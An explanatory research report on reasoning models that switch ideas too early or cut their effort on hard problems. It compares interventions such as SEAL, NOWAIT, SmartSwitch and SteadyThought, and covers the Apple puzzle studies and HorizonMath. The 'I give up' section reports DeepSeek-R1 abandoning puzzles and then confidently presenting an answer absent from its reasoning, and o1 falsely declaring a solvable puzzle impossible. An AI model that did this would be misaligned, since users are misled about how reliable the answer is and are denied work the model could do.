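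Chen and colleagues also found that penalising some words led the model to use other words to check its work and switch approach more often. Their own method, SEAL, changes the model's internal activations instead. They sorted the steps of many reasoning traces into those that carry on with the work and those that check it or change the approach. They then calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups and added it at the end of each step as the model reasoned, which pushed the model towards carrying on.

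SEAL raised accuracy on MATH500 by 11.0 points for the smallest model, 3.6 for the middle one and 0.6 for QwQ. SEAL discourages both checking and switching, so we can't tell from these gains which of the two was the problem.

NOWAIT goes further and bans the words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* to reduce overthinking. Their list of 17 words includes "wait" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "however" and "now".

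In tests of three models on three mathematics competitions, banning these words cut tokens by 13% to 31%. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME changed by −2.0, −0.7 and +2.0 points. The lack of a clear gain may suggest that early switching isn't a main cause of failure on hard mathematics, but the ban also affects useful checks, which could have cancelled out a benefit from less switching. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, one model used 60% fewer tokens and lost 7.25 points.

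### Sending the model back to a dropped idea

A penalty on switching ideas discourages a model from leaving bad ideas as well as good ones. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to intervene only when the model dropped a promising idea.

1. Software watches the trace for phrases such as "alternatively" or "let me try another approach".
2. When one appears, a second model scores the thought that came just before it. This is a process reward model, trained to judge steps of reasoning and not only final answers.
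3. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and adds a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea."
4. The reasoning model continues from there. The software intervenes at most three times per problem.

Zhang and colleagues also measured underthinking by counting thoughts shorter than 100 tokens. On MATH500, these short thoughts were more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. But like the counts of switching words in the last section, this doesn't show that the models abandoned more good ideas.

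SmartSwitch's reported gains are much larger than TIP's. On the 2025 AIME, it raised the accuracy of five models by 10 to 23 points. The next table shows results on the 2024 AIME, including some with slightly different score thresholds.

| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
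| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Such sharp peaks at 0.70 are hard to explain. In two of the paper's worked examples, the rescued thoughts scored between 0.705 and 0.712, so a threshold of 0.71 would have ruled out most of these interventions. But fewer interventions should move accuracy back towards the figure for no intervention. For the 7B model, accuracy instead fell 12 points below that figure.

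Chance may explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues write that they averaged 32 runs, but all ten of their main SmartSwitch scores on the two exams are multiples of one-thirtieth. A single run on 30 problems would always give such a multiple, while most averages of 32 runs would not. If these are single runs, the smallest model's scores at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.71 differ by only three problems.

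One of their comparisons still suggests that persistence only helps if something can pick out the right ideas. The smallest model scored 20.0% on the 2025 AIME with no intervention, and 18.9% when the software added the same prompt at every switch, up to the limit of three. When the scoring model chose when to intervene, it scored 36.7%. The gain may therefore come from the scoring model's judgement, which the reasoning model doesn't have. Three other scoring models, one of them ten times as large, brought accuracy to only 21% to 25%.

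Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler remedies on the smallest model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 31.3% with TIP, and to 29.0% with a prompt to explore each idea thoroughly.

### Training a model on ideas it could have finished

SteadyThought builds the choice between persisting and switching into the model's training, so it needs no scoring model afterwards.

1. The model answers 1,051 competition mathematics problems, and software divides each answer into thoughts.
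2. For each thought, the software gives the model only the question and that thought. It blocks words such as "wait", "but" and "however", which forces the model to continue to an answer.
3. The researchers keep the thought only if this continuation reaches the right answer.
4. They pair the successful continuation with what the model originally wrote after the thought, and train the model to prefer the continuation.

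To find the switches, the software looks for paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "another approach". It also looks for paragraph breaks where the model was unsure what to write next, both just before the break and just after. It measures this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. H is zero when one token has a probability of 1. The threshold for Qwen3-8B was 1.3, which is about the value of H when three or four tokens are equally likely. The threshold can detect switches that word lists miss. In one geometry problem, the model switched away from angles and arcs with the words "Let me think about the coordinates".

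The training minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(b × (k − r) − m)

k is the average log probability per token of the successful continuation, and r is the same average for the original text. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b and m are constants. The loss falls as the continuation becomes more likely relative to the original. Averaging per token reduces the influence of length, because longer texts usually have lower total log probabilities.

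The researchers compared SteadyThought with the other methods on MATH500, the 2024 AIME, school word problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change in tokens in brackets.

| Model | TIP | SEAL | NOWAIT | SteadyThought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.5 (−1%) | −1.1 (−21%) | −3.0 (−42%) | +1.9 (−30%) |
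| Qwen3-8B | +1.8 (−1%) | +2.4 (−9%) | +0.9 (−22%) | +4.0 (−35%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.2 (0%) | +1.1 (−2%) | −3.9 (−26%) | +2.3 (−19%) |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.1 (+1%) | +2.8 (−10%) | +0.8 (−18%) | +2.9 (−20%) |

SteadyThought improves accuracy the most for every model, although SEAL nearly matches it on the largest model. NOWAIT, which bans the words everywhere, lowered the 14B model's AIME accuracy from 60.4% to 49.2%.

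On questions about stories, common sense and medicine, SEAL cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 36%, while SteadyThought raised it slightly. A drop that large may mean the researchers misapplied SEAL, since they were testing a competing method.

Some of SteadyThought's gain may come from more answers finishing within the token limit. The researchers capped each response at 14,336 tokens, and a model that reaches the cap may stop before giving an answer. Under this cap, Qwen3-32B scored 67.1% on the 2024 AIME without SteadyThought and 73.8% with it. In the NOWAIT study, which allowed 32,768 tokens, the same model scored 81.3% with neither method. Other settings also differed, but the larger cap may have helped more than SteadyThought's training did.

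Qwen3-8B's four-point average gain with SteadyThought also depends heavily on programming, where its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. Without the programming test, the average gain is about 1.5 points. TIP, SEAL and NOWAIT also raised the programming score by 8 to 12 points. TIP did so with almost no change in output length, so something other than wasted tokens may have lowered the untreated score.

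### Why persisting can take fewer tokens

A model can pursue its ideas further and still write less, because finishing one idea can take fewer tokens than starting several. In the invented 8,000-token trace at the beginning of this report, the model needed only about a hundred more tokens to finish its first idea.

*SteadyThought* gives the example of a problem about the factors of a polynomial. Before training, Qwen3-8B went through 11 thoughts and reached the cap without an answer, but after training it solved the problem in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens.

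However, much of the saving probably comes from less overthinking. SteadyThought's largest cut on the four mathematics and programming tests was 64%, for Qwen3-8B on the school word problems. The model already got 95.6% of those problems right. The trained models also switched approaches less on problems they had solved before training. Once a model has found the answer, trying another approach usually just checks it.

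Most of the successful continuations were also much shorter than the text they replaced, so the training could have taught the models only to be brief. To test this, the researchers trained the smallest model to imitate the continuations without comparing them with the original text. Its traces became about as short as they did with SteadyThought, but its AIME accuracy fell from 27.5% to 22.9%, whereas SteadyThought raised it to 30.8%. The comparison at the switching point therefore seems to have taught the model more than brevity.

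### When the idea is wrong

Persistence is harmful when an idea can't work. In the 24 Game example from the last section, a model that starts with 6 − 4 can't reach 24, however long it continues.

Switching can also lead to a better method. In an example from *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model starts factoring numbers into primes, then switches to the Euclidean algorithm, which is usually much faster for large numbers. A strong penalty on switching could prevent such a switch.

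*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) provides some evidence that switching can help. The researchers had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer each question 16 times and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. They checked whether the model had already found the right answer before each transition word. They concluded that such words, "when used judiciously", can raise accuracy by extending the reasoning.

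The SteadyThought researchers tested whether their training made models too stubborn. They collected traces in which another model judged the first thought to be wrong, and had the models continue from that thought. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 23.5% of the time before training and 26.6% after. The smallest model improved from 13.2% to 20.3%. Training therefore didn't seem to harm the models' ability to abandon a wrong idea, although the token cap may again have favoured the shorter traces.

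Studies also disagree on whether models benefit from rechecking their work. Hu and colleagues cite one study that found reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing and another that found it is often superficial. A third found that reflection rarely changes the final answer, but that including it in training examples makes a model's first attempt more accurate. Removing all backtracking from the training data to save tokens might therefore produce a weaker model.

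### Was the switch to blame?

QwQ's result on the AIME is the best evidence that switching causes some wrong answers. TIP changed only the scores of switching words, Wang and colleagues had tuned it on other years' exams, and the gain was probably too large to be chance. But TIP fixed only about 9% of QwQ's wrong answers, while Wang and colleagues estimate that over 70% of wrong answers contain a promising thought. TIP also left most of the switching words in place, so a method that prevented more of the harmful switches might fix more answers.

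SteadyThought comes closer to a direct test because it makes the model finish the idea itself. Only 12% to 14% of the thoughts led to a usable training pair, but the model could probably have finished more, since the researchers discarded very long examples and blocked words that a correct solution might need.

A successful continuation also doesn't prove that the thought was useful. If a model solves a problem in 60% of fresh attempts, it might also succeed about 60% of the time after a useless thought, by ignoring it and starting again. To measure the harm from a switch, researchers could take traces that ended in wrong answers, go back to the switch and run the model many times in each of three ways, with the same token limit:

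- continuing the dropped idea
- continuing from just after the switch
- starting the problem again from nothing

Suppose these three runs succeed 40%, 25% and 25% of the time. Then switching lowered the success rate by 15 points, and continuing the dropped idea worked better than starting over. If the fresh start also succeeded 40% of the time, the dropped idea had no special value, and the model would have done just as well by starting over. *SteadyThought* reports only a version of the first run, and its results aren't limited to traces that ended in wrong answers.

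The results also come from a narrow set of models and tasks. DeepSeek-R1 is the only very large model in these experiments, none of the treated models dates from 2026, and most of the tests are in mathematics. TIP, SEAL and NOWAIT all need access to the model's token scores or activations as it reasons. People who use closed models can usually only ask for persistence in a prompt, and neither of the two prompts researchers tested made a clear difference.

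## Do models spend less effort on the hardest problems?

Sometimes a model ends its whole attempt at a problem instead of dropping one idea and trying another. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models tended to do this on the hardest puzzles. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty they used fewer, even though they had plenty of token budget left. This drop, called effort decline, has since turned up in some newer models but not in others, and it's unclear how many problems models get wrong because of it.

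### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with software. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

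The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini at medium and high effort, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning. Claude and the DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which depended on the model and the type of puzzle. The number of thinking tokens peaked close to that size and then dropped, most steeply for o3-mini and least steeply for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far thinking can scale.

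Their other results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out a method rather than finding one. Putting the full algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. The models that had to make thirty swaps in a row in *The Deterministic Horizon* seemed to fail in a similar way.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

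Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised two main objections to the set-up. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

A list of Tower of Hanoi moves takes about ten tokens per move, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could generate. When Lawsen instead asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for firm figures. The program is also a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out.

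This objection explains failures on the tallest stacks. It might also explain some of the drop in thinking on those stacks, since a 12-disk answer would use about 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens and leave fewer for reasoning. But models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes at most about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models stopped well short of the limit and suggests that they misjudge how many tokens they have left. In a trace that someone else had posted, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

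The second objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original study included such puzzles and scored every response to them as a failure. Stopping early is the right response to an impossible puzzle, so these cases aren't evidence of a reasoning collapse or a harmful drop in effort.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed stacks of more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. The revised results still showed the decline in thinking tokens.

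### What a second team found

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To deal with the output limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request.

Gemini still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the main obstacle. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard for it to solve. Total tokens fell too, but they are a worse measure of effort because a run that goes wrong at the first request ends there and uses few tokens. The team tested only one model, with ten attempts at each size.

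On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini used the most tokens on the one it struggled with most, which had five pairs and a boat for three. It reliably solved even the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

This result shows that larger puzzles aren't always harder, so charts that plot tokens against size can be misleading. The largest River Crossing puzzles were easy, so it would make sense for a model to use fewer tokens on them. In Tower of Hanoi, larger puzzles probably are harder, since accuracy kept falling as the stack grew.

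### o3-mini and the tents

Estermann and Wattenhofer saw the pattern before Apple's team did. Their March 2025 paper, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, tested models on Tents, a logic puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. A simple program can solve it in time proportional to the number of squares.

o3-mini's thinking tokens rose until the grid had about 100 squares and then fell. No model solved anything larger than that, so the peak came at the edge of what o3-mini could do. The two researchers didn't see the same decline in the other models they tested, which included DeepSeek-R1, although Apple's team later saw it in R1 on its own puzzles.

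They also compared low, medium and high effort. At higher settings, o3-mini's token use rose faster with grid size, and high effort let it solve grids of up to ten by ten. Some of its failures at lower settings therefore came from using too few tokens. At higher effort, o3-mini also used more tokens on small grids it could already solve, whereas in the tests of gpt-oss the setting made little difference on easy questions.

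### "No. I give up."

Token counts can't show why a model stopped, but models sometimes state a reason in their reasoning traces. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 594 word puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle on NPR, the American public radio network. The puzzles need only general knowledge, and hundreds of listeners solve a typical one. OpenAI's o1 got 61% right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45% and DeepSeek-R1 36%.

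R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles and Claude on 18, but both still gave answers. In one case R1 ended its reasoning with "No. I give up" and offered the pair "penne" and "penné", which appeared nowhere in the reasoning. It confidently explained how the pair met every condition. According to the radio transcript, 370 listeners had sent in the right answer to that puzzle. A user who saw only R1's final response would not have known that it had given up.

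Some of these judgements were wrong. One puzzle asked for a six-by-six square of letters with a word in every row and column, including four given words. A solution exists, but R1 stated in six of its ten responses that the puzzle needed a computer or couldn't be solved in reasonable time. o1 claimed that there was no solution and suggested that the reader check with software.

R1 could often recognise an answer it had failed to find. Wu and colleagues took 69 puzzles that o1 had solved and R1 never had, and gave R1 a right and a wrong answer to each. It chose the right one 96% of the time. So R1 usually had the knowledge it needed, and would probably have recognised the answer if it had come across it.

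Continuing might not have helped R1. Its accuracy levelled off well before 20,000 tokens, and in long traces the models stopped producing new candidates and repeated old ones. On 50 puzzles, R1 did not stop in time and was still reasoning at its limit of 32,768 tokens. Starting again worked better, and with ten attempts at each puzzle, R1 matched o1's accuracy.

### Problems nobody has solved

Those studies used models from early 2025 and mostly small puzzles. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much harder problems. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, 103 of which were unsolved when the researchers collected them. Each answer is something software can check, such as an exact formula for a constant or an arrangement of points that beats the best one known.

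The researchers sorted the problems into four levels based on expert opinion. Level 0 holds ten solved problems. Level 1 problems look solvable with known techniques, level 2 problems need significant new insights, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. Nearly all the models ran at their highest effort setting, and each generally got one attempt per problem.

The table gives the average number of output tokens, in thousands, for failed attempts only. Successful attempts tend to be short and are more common at level 0, so including them would lower the average for the easy problems.

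| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

From level 0 to level 3, the average fell by 27% for Claude, 31% for DeepSeek and 36% for Gemini. GLM's fell by only 9%, and Kimi's rose by 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro isn't in the table because the researchers report its figures only for all attempts combined. Those figures rose from 34,900 tokens at level 0 to 51,200 at level 1, then fell to 26,900 at level 3, which resembles the curve Apple's team described.

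The decline is less dramatic than it looks. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each solved three of the ten level 0 problems, so their level 0 averages cover only the other seven attempts. More than half of each model's decline comes between level 0 and level 1, and from level 1 to level 3 the averages fell by only 10% to 18%. The levels may also contain different kinds of problem, some of which take more writing than others.

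### More switching, and sometimes less thinking

Wang, Motwani and colleagues also used a list of keywords to count how often the three open models changed strategy. Between level 0 and level 3, the number of switches per 1,000 tokens rose from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek, from 1.04 to 3.00 for GLM and from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi. The researchers' simplest interpretation is that models give up on each approach sooner when a problem is hard and spend less effort overall.

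The changes in switching and token use don't fit that interpretation well. Kimi switched most often at every difficulty level, and its switching rate more than doubled, but it spent slightly more tokens on the hardest problems. DeepSeek cut its tokens the most of the three models, yet its switching rate rose the least. Claude and Gemini have no switching counts because their raw reasoning is hidden.

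Keyword counts also don't show whether a switch was a mistake, as the puzzle research on underthinking found. On HorizonMath, frequent switching may be how a model searches for a formula. In one trace, DeepSeek tried one combination of functions after another to match the approximate volume of a shape related to a knot, ruling out each guess in a line or two.

Near the end of that trace, DeepSeek wrote "I need to accept that I cannot find it" and, a little later, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something." It then submitted a guess. Some of its traces also hint at time pressure, although the prompt mentioned no time limit. On another problem, it wrote "Wow!" when a simple formula matched. The model learned to produce such remarks, and they may not reveal what made it stop.

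### Some of the problems were within reach

Most models solved none of the 103 unsolved problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro found new solutions to three at level 1: a better bound on Ramsey numbers (which describe how large a network can get before it must contain a certain pattern), a smaller shape for a version of the Kakeya problem in geometry, and an exact formula for an integral from physics. GPT-5.6 Sol, at max effort, solved the same three and three more at level 2. Experts checked all six solutions, but the new formulas still lack a formal proof, though they match the known values to many digits. No model solved any level 3 problems.

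At least six of the problems were therefore solvable by an AI system in mid-2026, but longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's success. Sol averaged 37,100 tokens per problem, less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's 80,300, and its successful attempts averaged only 18,400. Token counts from different models are only roughly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Sol found better approaches, or identified them sooner. Another 40,000 tokens might not have been enough for Claude to match Sol's results.

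### Where models keep going

On more ordinary hard tasks, recent evidence points the other way. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose questions combine several kinds of reasoning, found that token use rose steadily with difficulty, even on the hardest questions. These figures are averages over many models and settings, so they could hide a decline in a few of them. The hardest questions may also not be hard enough to make models cut their reasoning short.

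Claude Opus 4.6 cut its effort on the hardest HorizonMath problems, but on another task it reasoned for longer when it failed. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested it on translating material from a logic textbook into a formal language that software can check. Its median reasoning was four to six times as long on attempts that failed as on those that passed.

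People may be quicker than models to give up on hard problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with six open reasoning models. Both take longer over the same problems, but the paper reports that people disengage once they run into difficulty, while the models persist.

### Three reasons to stop

Stopping early is reasonable when a problem is out of the model's reach, as some of the hardest may be. Under the ideal stopping rule described earlier, a model quits when no amount of further reasoning would be worthwhile, as a good student does in an exam. The five models that solved none of the unsolved HorizonMath problems lost little by stopping a bit sooner on the hardest ones.

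But if they had judged this accurately, they would have stopped much sooner. Claude spent an average of 73,900 tokens on each level 3 problem it failed. Whether they were right to stop also depends on what the answer is worth. For a real breakthrough, spending another 50 cents on tokens could be worthwhile even if success is very unlikely.

Models don't seem to consider a question's value when deciding how much to think about it. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with one token budget for the whole exam. The points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much they thought about it. They spent more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation weakened as the budget per question shrank, from 0.33 with 5 questions to 0.11 with 20. The researchers conclude that models react to difficulty after starting a question and don't plan for it.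 If so, a model that gives up on a problem probably didn't assess the whole problem beforehand.

Training is another possible cause. A penalty on length can make a quick wrong guess score higher than a long attempt that usually fails, as the earlier example showed. Even without a penalty, a model may learn the length of reasoning that suited its training problems and tend to stop near that length. Differences between models support this explanation. Neither Gemini nor Claude solved any level 3 problems, but Gemini stopped after about 20,000 tokens and Claude after about 74,000. Something other than the problems must have caused that difference, but the developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm what.

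The third possibility is that the model misjudges its chances of solving the problem. o1's false claim about the word square is a clear case, and so are some of R1's "I give up" responses to puzzles it could solve on another try. Lawsen's suggestion that models misjudge how much room they have for an answer also fits this explanation.

These explanations can overlap, because training could teach a model both to recognise hopeless problems and to mistake solvable ones for hopeless. But they imply different results if software stops the model from ending its reasoning and makes it continue.

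| Explanation | The model's estimate of its chances | If it has to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem is out of reach | Low and accurate | It almost never succeeds |
| Training taught it to stop at a certain length | Not closely tied to when it stops | It sometimes succeeds |
| It misjudges its chances | Too low | It succeeds more often than it estimated |

To test whether a model stops because it underestimates its chances of solving a problem or out of habit, researchers could ask it to estimate those chances just before it stops. They could also tell it that the problem has a known solution. This should make a model that underestimates its chances think for longer, but should have less effect on one that stops out of habit.

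### When a model has to continue

The closest match to this test in the puzzle studies is a second experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in which two copies of Gemini took turns at Tower of Hanoi and could each see the other's latest moves. The pair kept trying, used more tokens on taller stacks and made mostly legal moves, but they went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

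More effort produced no more solutions at eight disks, which fits the first explanation. The support is weak, though, because the conversation itself seems to have hurt performance. The pair already struggled with four disks, which a single copy handled better.

Wu and colleagues' ten attempts per puzzle showed that many puzzles R1 failed once were within its ability, which points to the other two explanations. Their result also shows a flaw in the test, because a model that has started to repeat itself may gain nothing from 20,000 more tokens and still solve the problem from a fresh start. If continuing fails, the problem could be beyond the model's ability, or the model could be stuck. A fair experiment would compare continuing with starting again, using the same amount of computation, and include only problems the model had abandoned.

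Agent work allows a simpler check. Suppose a coding agent converts 30 of the 50 files in a migration, then reports that it can't finish. Its work so far is saved, so a developer can tell it to carry on. If it then converts the other 20 and the tests pass, it stopped too soon. If it fails in the same place three times, a new session, a stronger model or a person who knows the code is more likely to help than another request to keep trying.
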